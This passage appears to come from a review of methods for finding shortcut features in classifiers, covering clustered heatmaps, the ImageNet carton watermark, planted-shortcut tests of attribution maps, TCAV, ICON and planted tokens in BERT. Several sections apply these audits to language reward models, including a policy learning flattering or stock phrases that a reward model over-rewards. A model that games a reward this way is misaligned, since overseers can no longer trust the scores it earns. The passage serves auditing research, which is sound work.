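Lapuschkin and colleagues also used the eigenvalues to decide which of the 20 PASCAL categories to examine first. They ranked the categories by the second-smallest eigenvalue, which is low when a class nearly splits in two. For the Fisher-vector classifier, "horse" came first and "boat" second. The classifier recognised boats by the water around and below them, and it counted features of the boats as evidence against the category.

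For the neural network, the most surprising result was in the "aeroplane" class. The network needed square inputs, so its developers had padded wide photographs above and below by repeating the edge pixels. In pictures of planes in flight, this usually produced bands of plain blue. SpRAy separated out a small group of heatmaps with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges. The researchers had missed these borders when they inspected the heatmaps by hand.

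They then tried other ways of making the pictures square. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score of the aeroplane pictures. Random noise in the added bands lowered it most, while plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping the picture or using a random colour. In pictures without aeroplanes, a plain blue border raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The border clearly affected the network's output, but it was a secondary cue. Most of the relevance was on the aeroplanes, so in an average over the whole category, the network would have appeared to be using the right part of the picture.

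Cues that a model uses in almost every picture are harder to find this way, because they do not divide the class. The Fisher-vector classifier relied on empty sky, especially in the upper left of the picture, to recognise aeroplanes. This was visible in a two-dimensional plot of the heatmaps but barely affected the eigenvalues. The water behind the boats was also nearly universal and produced only one or two weakly separated groups.

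### Ranking the thousand categories of ImageNet

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 categories but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated the ranking with a separability score, τ. They describe each heatmap by its entries in the leading eigenvectors, as in the example above, and divide the heatmaps into clusters. If x is one heatmap's entries, μₖ the average of cluster k and μ the overall average, the spread within and between clusters is

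S(within) = Σₖ Σₓ (x − μₖ)(x − μₖ)ᵀ, where x runs over the members of cluster k

S(between) = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

Fisher discriminant analysis finds the directions in which the spread between clusters is largest relative to the spread within them, and measures how well the clusters separate along those directions. The score τ is the average of this measure over several clusterings of the same heatmaps. A high τ means the model treats some pictures in the class very differently from the rest.

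Anders and colleagues first tested τ on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, they trained a network on a version of the data in which 20% of that digit's examples had a distinctive colour. They then coloured every validation image to see whether the network had learned to use the colour. If it had, it would mistake many of the other digits for the one coloured in training.

In most cases, the heatmaps split into two clusters only if the network relied on the colour. Six digits had a high τ. For five of them (0, 3, 6, 7 and 9), accuracy on the coloured images was below 30%, compared with 98% to 99% on ordinary ones. The sixth was 1, whose network was confused much less often, so τ overstated the problem. For 8, τ was close to zero even though the network often mistook coloured digits for 8s. The test also depended on keeping the heatmap's three colour channels separate.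 Researchers often add them together for display, which would have discarded the colour information.

On ImageNet, the category with the highest τ was "laptop". Its most distinct cluster contained near-identical computer-generated pictures of the same laptop, shown from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid. A model may well use that image as a shortcut. But the high score reflects repetition in the dataset as much as the model's behavior, since near-copies would have similar heatmaps under almost any model.

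Clusters lower in the ranking showed garbage trucks with the same watermark, mountain bikes with a grey border, and stoles on mannequins, where the heatmaps highlighted the mannequins' heads. To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked for likely shortcuts in the 20 highest-ranked categories, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones, using their own judgement of what belonged to each category. Within the top 20, a higher τ was a strong sign of a likely shortcut. In the other two sets, the order was little better than random, and even the bottom 20 contained some candidates. τ is useful for deciding where to look first, but a category with a low τ may still contain a shortcut.

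A distinct cluster may also have little effect on the model's decisions. The garbage-truck watermark had a well-separated cluster with high relevance on the mark itself, but adding the watermark to every validation picture hardly changed accuracy. Patterns from jigsaw puzzles and a watermark from the "carton" category reduced accuracy far more.

### The watermark on cartons

Many training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" category have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. Anders and colleagues found the watermark as a cluster, and Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) measured its effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The characters are the names of carton factories or their contacts, so the watermark probably became linked to cartons through sellers' pictures on the web. None of the "carton" pictures in the validation set has it. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, against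 76% of validation pictures overall.

Li and colleagues put a transparent watermark in the middle of every validation image, using the Chinese word for "shortcut" in place of a factory's name. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. CLIP's accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points, even though it had not been trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, so the association between watermarks and cartons was still present in a much larger dataset.

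The watermark affects other categories too. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of characters to 998 pictures and measured how well each category's score in 20 networks separated the marked pictures from the originals. Digits and Latin and Hindi letters mostly raised the scores of categories that often contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, one of the networks, 285 of the 1,000 category scores were sensitive to Chinese characters. The measure reflects how consistently a score moves, not how far, so many of the 285 may never change a decision. A search that clusters the pictures of one category at a time could easily miss these effects.

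Some cartons also have a small watermark from the online marketplace Alibaba in the bottom-right corner, but Anders and colleagues found that adding it to other pictures had only a weak effect. They suggest that this is because the mark appears in many categories, which makes it a poor clue to any one of them, and because training software usually takes random crops of each picture, which would often cut off the corner. By the same reasoning, networks trained on random crops probably make little use of timestamps or domain names near the edge of a picture, even if a person browsing the dataset would notice them first. The horse tag was also near the edge, but the Fisher-vector classifier could still use it because it processed whole photographs.

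### Splitting each explanation into parts

SpRAy puts each picture in one group, although a model may use several cues in the same picture. A carton with a watermark is also a brown box, and its heatmap mixes the evidence from both. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, divide the explanation itself. Their method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), works with a layer inside the network and looks for sets of directions, called subspaces, that account for separate parts of the output. The relevance of subspace k is

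Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa)ᵀ(Uₖᵀc)

Here a is the list of activations in that layer, the columns of Uₖ are the directions that make up the subspace, and cⱼ is the relevance of neuron j divided by its activation. Multiplying by Uₖᵀ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace. The subspaces are at right angles to each other and together make up the layer's whole activation space, so their relevances add up to the total. For "basketball", the method separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

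The formula includes c because a direction can vary a lot between pictures without affecting the output. Methods that use only activations may pick up such directions, or miss a shortcut that is a small part of what the network represents. Anders and colleagues saw this when they put a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, another image collection. A method that detects outliers among the activations was no better than chance at finding the altered pictures. It worked perfectly when the patch was on pictures of other objects falsely labelled "airplane". But the first result is hard to interpret, because the network may have made little use of a patch it did not need.

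Chormai and colleagues compared DRSA with SpRAy on the carton watermark, using four subspaces for DRSA and four clusters for SpRAy. One subspace highlighted the watermark's characters, and its relevance separated watermarked from ordinary cartons with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for SpRAy's best cluster. This is a modest advantage on one already known shortcut. Chormai and colleagues expect a larger advantage when a shortcut appears in different places, because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell and the watermark is nearly always in the middle.

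### Asking people to label what the network has learned

Another approach starts from the network's features and has people judge which ones belong to the category. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) took the five most important features (individual neurons) for each of 232 categories and showed online workers on Mechanical Turk the five pictures that activated each one most. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the search to all 1,000 categories and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them. In 15 categories, all five features were spurious.

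Five pictures may mislead people about what a neuron responds to, so the second study had workers check whether the same attribute stood out in a larger set of pictures. It did for 96% of the features that belonged to the category but only 87% of the spurious ones. People can therefore interpret most of these features from a few examples, but they are less reliable on spurious features, which matter most in an audit.

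A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used combinations of neurons instead. The score for a category is a weighted sum of the activations in the network's last hidden layer. If φ(x) is the list of activations and wₖ the list of weights for category k, then

ψₖ(x) = wₖ ⊙ φ(x)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so that ψₖ(x) lists what each neuron adds to the score. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to these lists for all the training pictures of a category. Each direction contributes a definite amount to the score, and the contributions add up to the full score apart from a constant.

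One direction for "hummingbird" corresponded to red bird feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the training pictures. *Salient ImageNet* had missed the feeders because its top five neurons for that category responded to similar pictures. Principal components are at right angles to each other, so they tend to pick out different subgroups.

For each direction, a computer also altered a plain grey image to maximize the direction's contribution to the score. If the result looked like a bird feeder with no bird, the feeder alone was probably enough to produce the answer "hummingbird". This step required a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because an ordinary network would have produced meaningless noise. A researcher spent about 45 seconds examining ten directions for each category and finished all 1,000 categories in about 13 hours. A second person then removed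 doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 categories. The total is lower than the 630 from the *Salient ImageNet* project partly because Neuhaus and colleagues counted only features that seemed able to trigger the category without the object.

They checked some of these features on real photographs by using the new directions to search 9 million pictures from another collection. They found bird feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas. Four different networks assigned all of these pictures to the missing category. Real photographs avoid the odd edges that cutting and pasting can leave. But the researchers kept only pictures that fooled the networks, so the results show that a feeder can produce the wrong answer, not how often it does.

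### Clustering the model's mistakes

Some methods use the model's errors instead of its explanations. Domino, published in 2022, embeds images and text in a shared space, looks for groups of similar images on which the model does badly, and suggests a description for each group. Such methods need only the model's predictions and the correct labels, so they work without access to the model's internals.

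Error searches need mistakes, though, and the tagged horses would never have appeared in a list of errors because the Fisher-vector classifier got them right. An error search would have been more useful for the carton watermark. ResNet-50 misclassified about half of the validation cartons, so the search would probably have flagged "carton" as a weak category. But the misclassified pictures would all show ordinary boxes, and nothing in them would point to the missing Chinese characters. Searching errors and searching explanations are therefore likely to find different things, and running both takes little effort.

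### What a clustering search needs

All the explanation-based searches need explanations that a computer can compare. SpRAy can group pictures by a shared cue only if the cue falls in roughly the same place in each one. Anders and colleagues relaxed this requirement by clustering relevance at layers inside the network, where the same feature can be recognised in different positions. Simple artifacts, such as the grey border around the mountain bike pictures, separated best at the input, while the clusters in the "swimming trunks" class separated best at an intermediate layer. One of those clusters consisted of pictures of men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not count as evidence for them.

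The subgroup also has to be large enough. The horse tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and the colour in the MNIST test was on exactly a fifth of the pictures of one digit. Rarer cues are harder to find because of how SpRAy builds its graph. In a class of 1,300 pictures, the rule k = log n gives each heatmap seven neighbours, so a group of seven or fewer pictures must have links to pictures outside it. Larger groups can still go undetected if their heatmaps vary.

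Finally, a person has to decide what a cluster means. In "swimming trunks", the cluster of bare upper bodies was only the third most distinct of 32, and the first two contained valid examples of swimming trunks. A better score would not remove the need for this judgement. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains that two causal accounts can predict the same training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable elsewhere. Deciding which feature to trust therefore requires knowledge from outside the data.

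### Clustering explanations of text

Text has no counterpart to the cells of a grid, because the tenth word of one response has nothing to do with the tenth word of another. But inside a language model, every response produces lists of activations of the same length, however many words it contains. One can therefore cluster responses by the relevance of each neuron in a chosen layer, summed over all the words, or by the relevance of each subspace from a method like DRSA. A flattering phrase would then contribute to the same entries wherever it appeared.

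The decomposition that Neuhaus and colleagues used suits reward models well because the reward, like a category score, is usually a weighted sum of the last token's activations, r(x) = w · φ(x). Each entry of ψ(x) = w ⊙ φ(x) is the amount that one activation adds to the reward. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the entries of ψ(A) − ψ(B) add up to r(A) − r(B), so the reward's arbitrary zero point cancels out. For example, if w = (2, −1), φ(A) = (3, 1) and φ(B) = (1, 2), then ψ(A) = (6, −1) and ψ(B) = (2, −2). Their difference is (4, 1), and the reward difference is 5. An auditor could cluster thousands of these differences and read a few response pairs from each cluster.

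Some of the difficulties with pictures would remain. The auditor would have to cluster the responses to one kind of prompt at a time, or the clusters might only separate the kinds of prompt. Rare phrases would still be hard to find, though less so among responses picked by best-of-N selection. Naming the clusters is the harder problem, and it would be worse than with pictures. A person can see that ten pictures share a watermark, but ten responses in a cluster may all be long, polite, well organised and full of headings, and any of these could have raised the reward.

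## Controlled tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a shortcut. They add a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training pictures of one class, train a model and check that it relies on the cue. They also train a clean model on unaltered pictures. If the method highlights the tag for both models, the result for the clean model is a false alarm.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested attribution maps, TCAV and influence functions with planted shortcuts. The methods could often confirm a visible shortcut the tester already suspected, but did not reliably reveal one the tester did not know about.

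### Building the faulty and clean models

In the study, models estimated bone age from hand X-rays (five age groups), graded arthritis from knee X-rays (five grades) or recognised ten dog breeds. In each task, the researchers planted a cue (a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) in one class. In the bone-age task, the cue marked children who had not reached puberty.

A model trained on such pictures may still ignore the cue, so Adebayo and colleagues defined a spurious score. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the model assigned to some other class, added the cue, and counted how many the model now assigned to the cue's class j:

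spurious score = P(model predicts j with the cue added | it predicted another class without it)

If adding the tag changes the answer to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 such pictures, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as reliant on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

These thresholds leave out the models in between, which might well have included the network that used blue borders as a secondary cue for aeroplanes. The tests therefore cover models in which the shortcut nearly always decides the answer, and these should be the easiest to catch.

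### How well attribution maps found the tag

The researchers tested four attribution methods: the input gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, and Guided Backprop. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU.

They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used it in three measures:

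- **Known-signal detection** compares the faulty model's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the faulty model's map of an untagged picture with the clean model's map of the same picture. A high value is bad, because the faulty model looks normal.
- **False alarm** compares the clean model's map of a tagged picture with the faulty model's map of it. A high value is bad, because the clean model looks faulty.

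A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the clean model's map with the ideal tag-only map. The results for tags were:

| Task | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | Clean model against tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
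| Knee | Known-signal detection | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | Cause for concern | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| | False alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| | Clean model against tag-only map | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Known-signal detection | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | Cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| | False alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| | Clean model against tag-only map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

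Guided Backprop had the highest detection score in every task, and also the highest false-alarm score. Someone who tested it only on faulty models would have picked it as the best method.

The dog results are the most troubling. With the plain gradient, the clean model's map resembled the tag-only map slightly more than the faulty model's map did (0.76 against 0.71). With the other three methods, the faulty model's map had the higher similarity, but by no more than 0.07. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted in one of these maps would have learned little about whether the model used the tag.

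Attribution worked worse on the blurred backgrounds, with detection scores between 0.13 and 0.35, so even a tester who knew about the blur would have struggled to confirm it. This result is less certain than the one for tags, because the bone-age blur models score 0.49 to 0.92 in another table of the same paper, on what seems to be the same measure, and the paper does not explain the difference.

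### Why maps highlight cues the model does not use

An earlier study offers a partial explanation for Guided Backprop. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map cannot help to debug a model if it stays the same when the model changes. Their first check replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do.

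In another check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing about how pictures relate to their real labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

The gradient passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which computes its map at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A printed tag has many sharp edges, which would explain why Guided Backprop highlights it in both faulty and clean models.

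Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers and ignored the signs of the attributions, but with the signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. The outline persists because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by (xᵢ − xᵢ′), the difference between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets zero attribution whatever the network computes, so a white digit on a black background always shows up as a digit.

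*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the images used. It tested images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object in trained networks and produced visibly different maps for a network with random weights. When an image has a single central object, a map of the edges can look much like a map of what matters. A method that fails the original check may therefore still depend on the model, and passing it on one set of images is only weak evidence that it does.

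An experiment in *Feature salience* (2026) suggests that the problem extends well beyond Guided Backprop. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and the third version had no watermarks. The confounded networks clearly learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced test pictures.

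The researchers then divided the average attribution inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, regardless of which version of the data the network had trained on. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced pictures explained at most 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained on pictures without watermarks.

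When Clark and colleagues inverted the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, the networks performed as before. But for some methods the watermark now reduced the attribution in its area instead of increasing it, and the results for two variants of LRP changed in opposite directions.

Clark and colleagues argue that earlier successes, including the horse tag, should be re-examined, because a heatmap may highlight a prominent tag whether or not the model uses it. This weakens the heatmap as evidence, but two other findings support the case that the Fisher-vector classifier used the tag. On the same photographs, its heatmaps highlighted the tag and the neural network's did not, which visual prominence alone would not predict. Removing the tag also changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values of all their maps, which discarded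 the signs that had separated trained networks from random ones in the 2018 checks. Their 3% might have been larger with the signs kept.

A balanced network may still need to detect a watermark to subtract it from the dog underneath. Statisticians use the term "suppressor" for a feature that carries no information about the label but helps the model read another feature that does. A map that highlights a suppressor correctly shows what the model uses, even though the model has no shortcut. A reward model could likewise track the length of a response to discount it.

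### Whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues based their pessimism about unknown shortcuts partly on the cause-for-concern measure. But for tags, the measure was only 0.32 to 0.42 with the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb. The faulty and clean models produced visibly different maps even for pictures without a tag. This difference is of little practical use, because an auditor usually has one model and no clean copy to compare it with.

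A difference between the maps may not come from the shortcut, because two clean networks that start from different random weights can also produce different maps. The three measures do not include a comparison between two clean networks.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, designed a test that handles both problems. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks from different starting weights. They generated explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained a separate classifier, in place of a human auditor, to recognise which explanations came from faulty networks. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 faulty and 30 clean networks. Guessing would give a score of about 50%.

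The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss ≈ 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of faulty networks and those of clean ones. D is 0 if the two sets follow the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. In practice the classifiers were not good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

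The tests used two sets of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted cue was a small square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole picture. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients. The last column below covers only pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it.

| Collection | Cue | Heatmaps | Influential training examples | Concepts | Heatmaps, unrelated pictures |
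|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
| | Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% | 100% |
| | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% | 99.7% |
| | Noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% | 98.4% |

Explanations therefore contain information about a shortcut even when the cue is missing from the image. On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a faulty network almost perfectly from heatmaps in which Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing suspicious.

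This result contradicts the title of the earlier paper less than it seems to. The classifier learned from 140 networks with known labels, and the faulty ones all had the same planted cue as the networks in the test. The classifier was given no description of the cue, but whoever built the training set had to know what it was. A classifier trained to detect networks that use stripes might miss networks that use a tag. The images were also far simpler than X-rays. The result shows that the information exists, while the study by Adebayo and colleagues examines what an auditor can do with it.

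Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with SSIM. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, the known-signal detection score was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for a perfect explainer. Their own score fell to 51.2%, as it should. However, Adebayo and colleagues had measured almost no similarity between two images of random noise, so SSIM probably depends heavily on how the maps are scaled. The differences within Cardozo and colleagues' table are more informative than the absolute values.

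The cause-for-concern measure also assumes that the auditor has only pictures without the cue. But an auditor who does not know about a tag may still come across it, as Bach and colleagues did with the horse tag. The assumption is more realistic for cues that are rare in the auditor's data, such as a phrase that a policy learns to produce only after long training against a reward model.

### Concepts and influential examples

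TCAV needs a list of concepts to test. For bone age, Adebayo and colleagues used the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines. When they added the planted cue to the list, TCAV separated faulty from clean models for the tag and the stripes, but not for the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand, the scores of faulty and clean models were statistically indistinguishable, so an auditor who didn't think to test for a tag would have missed the problem.

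A method called ACE tries to remove this dependence by cutting pictures into segments and using the segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the attribution maps in this study, but that may not hold in general. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) planted the dark rim of a microscope lens in pictures of melanoma, then audited a network trained without the rim. As the correlation between the rim and melanoma in the test sets rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the rim. The scores from two kinds of concept vector were also well above zero. The network had not changed, so the false alarms came from the data used for the audit.

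A probe measures whether a concept can be predicted from the network's activations. If the network represents melanoma, and most of the melanomas in the test set have a rim, then the activations predict the rim. Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, considers all the concepts and the correct label together. It assigns each a share of the variance in a layer's activations, and where two overlap, the stronger one gets the shared part. The remainder counts as unexplained:

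Σₖ importance(concept k) + unexplained share = 1

Here the correct label counts as one of the concepts. ICON attributed less than 1% of the output to the rim in the clean network's last two layers on all nine test sets. In networks trained with the rim on up to 90% of the melanomas, the rim's share rose to 43%.

ICON's results can still be misleading. The method assumes that a layer encodes concepts linearly, and it assigns overlap to the stronger concept by convention, not because of anything found in the network. It also can't find a concept that is missing from the list, though a large unexplained share suggests that something may be missing. The warning about probes matters for reward models because detailed answers also tend to be long, so a probe for either feature will partly detect the other.

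Rane and colleagues also covered partial reliance, which the 2022 thresholds leave out, by varying how often the planted cue appeared. *Hide and Seek* (2026) similarly added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training pictures. As the networks came to depend on the block, their accuracy on pictures without it fell, and so did the attribution that the paper's method gave to real concepts. The correlation between the two was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on the other. A drop in this attribution is therefore a useful warning sign that a network relies less on the right features, but it does not identify the block as the cause.

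Adebayo and colleagues found that influence functions could give false confidence in a different way. For a tagged test picture, the faulty model's most influential training examples included more tagged pictures, so a tester who chose a tagged picture could confirm the shortcut. But researchers sometimes judge these rankings by how many of the top examples belong to the same class as the test picture. The faulty models scored better than the clean ones on this measure, presumably because the tag gave pictures in the class a shared feature.

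### Two hundred people judge the models

Similarity scores may not reflect what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants looked at dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and gave the other group no hint. A control condition offered only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

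| | Clean model, no hint | Clean model, hint | Faulty model, no hint | Faulty model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they were given a hint (median of 2). A TCAV chart can list the tag by name, so these participants probably only needed to find its bar, whereas the SmoothGrad group had to judge whether a highlighted area mattered.

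Even without a hint, all three types of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With influence functions, the clean model's rating was also 3, so these explanations may only have made people more doubtful in general. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the clean model's rating stayed at 4, so people had some sense that the faulty model was worse, but not enough to reject it. The hint did not help people who saw only predictions, and they rated the faulty model higher than the clean one.

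Poor explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 online participants tried to learn how image classifiers behave, including one trained on biased pictures of wolves and huskies. Participants who saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, with no information about the classifier, became worse at predicting its decisions than those who saw no explanation. If Clark and colleagues are right that common attribution maps mostly reflect what stands out, these maps may mislead some auditors in the same way.

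### Planted words in text classifiers

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) is the test with planted shortcuts closest to language reward models, because it also used models that process text. It tested BERT, a transformer like today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design that processes text word by word. The models classified whether film reviews were positive (the SST2 and IMDB datasets) or whether comments were toxic.

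The tests were designed because attribution methods often disagree about text. In one review, one method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score. Nobody could tell which method was right without knowing what the classifier used.

Bastings and colleagues therefore invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original data and planted rules of three kinds:

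- **Single token.** One token means "positive" and another means "negative".
- **Token in context.** These tokens determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Two tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts. For example, sentiment classifiers learn to use ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" alone means little.

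To plant a rule, the researchers copied some of the reviews, inserted the tokens at random positions, and labeled each copy according to the rule, which made the dataset 20% larger. They confirmed that classifiers trained on the altered data relied on the planted tokens by testing them on texts that all contained the shortcut. These classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

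Each method was scored by precision at k. For a shortcut of k tokens, this is the share of the method's k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. The IMDB results below are for long reviews, about ten times the length of those in SST2.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
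| Gradient, mean of the entries | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, "mask" or "unknown" token as baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

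The first two rows use the same gradient. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a vector, and the user has to reduce it to a single score. Using the vector's magnitude as the score found nearly all the planted tokens in BERT. Using the mean of its entries found fewer than half, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. Another research group had found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to that group's use of the mean.

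Methods that did well on single-token shortcuts did not always do well on two-token rules. The method that worked best on BERT was mediocre on the LSTM for the two-token rules. A precision near 0.5 on these rules often means that the method found one of the two tokens and missed the other. For integrated gradients, replacing the baseline of zeros with BERT's "mask" token raised single-token precision from 0.59 to 0.99, but increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

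Two features of the design probably make the methods look better than they are. First, the planted tokens had no other use in the data, whereas a real stock phrase also carries meaning. Second, Bastings and colleagues measured precision only on classifiers that had learned the shortcut. They did not measure how often the same methods rank the planted tokens highest in a clean classifier, the case in which Guided Backprop had failed on images. The vector's length is also never negative, so for a reward model it could not distinguish a phrase that raises the reward from one that lowers it.

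Later work has tried to base a method on how these models process text. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) found that a shortcut word changes the behavior of particular attention heads, the components that move information between words, and used those heads to score each word. Like gradients, this method requires access to the model's internals.

### Searches that start without a suspect

In most of these tests, the researchers checked whether a method would highlight a cue whose location they knew. Some tests from 2026 required the method to name the cue, which is harder. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five correlations in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The automated search clearly described three of the four, but it described the last, the sound of wind, only as a continuous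 sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers without a shortcut. These results are better than most of those for images, but the test covered only five planted correlations.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) split the activations of biased image classifiers into a few concepts without using bias labels. On a bird dataset where the background predicts the species, it consistently recovered a concept made up mostly of background. This kind of search can produce a list of candidate shortcuts that TCAV or ICON could then test.

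*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns in text and write each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false. It keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, then edits each one out of the text to test whether a classifier relies on it. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, ten patterns correlated with a label. BERT relied on nine of them, but RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same pairs, relied on only six. On sentiment data, the method found correlated patterns but none that the classifier used.

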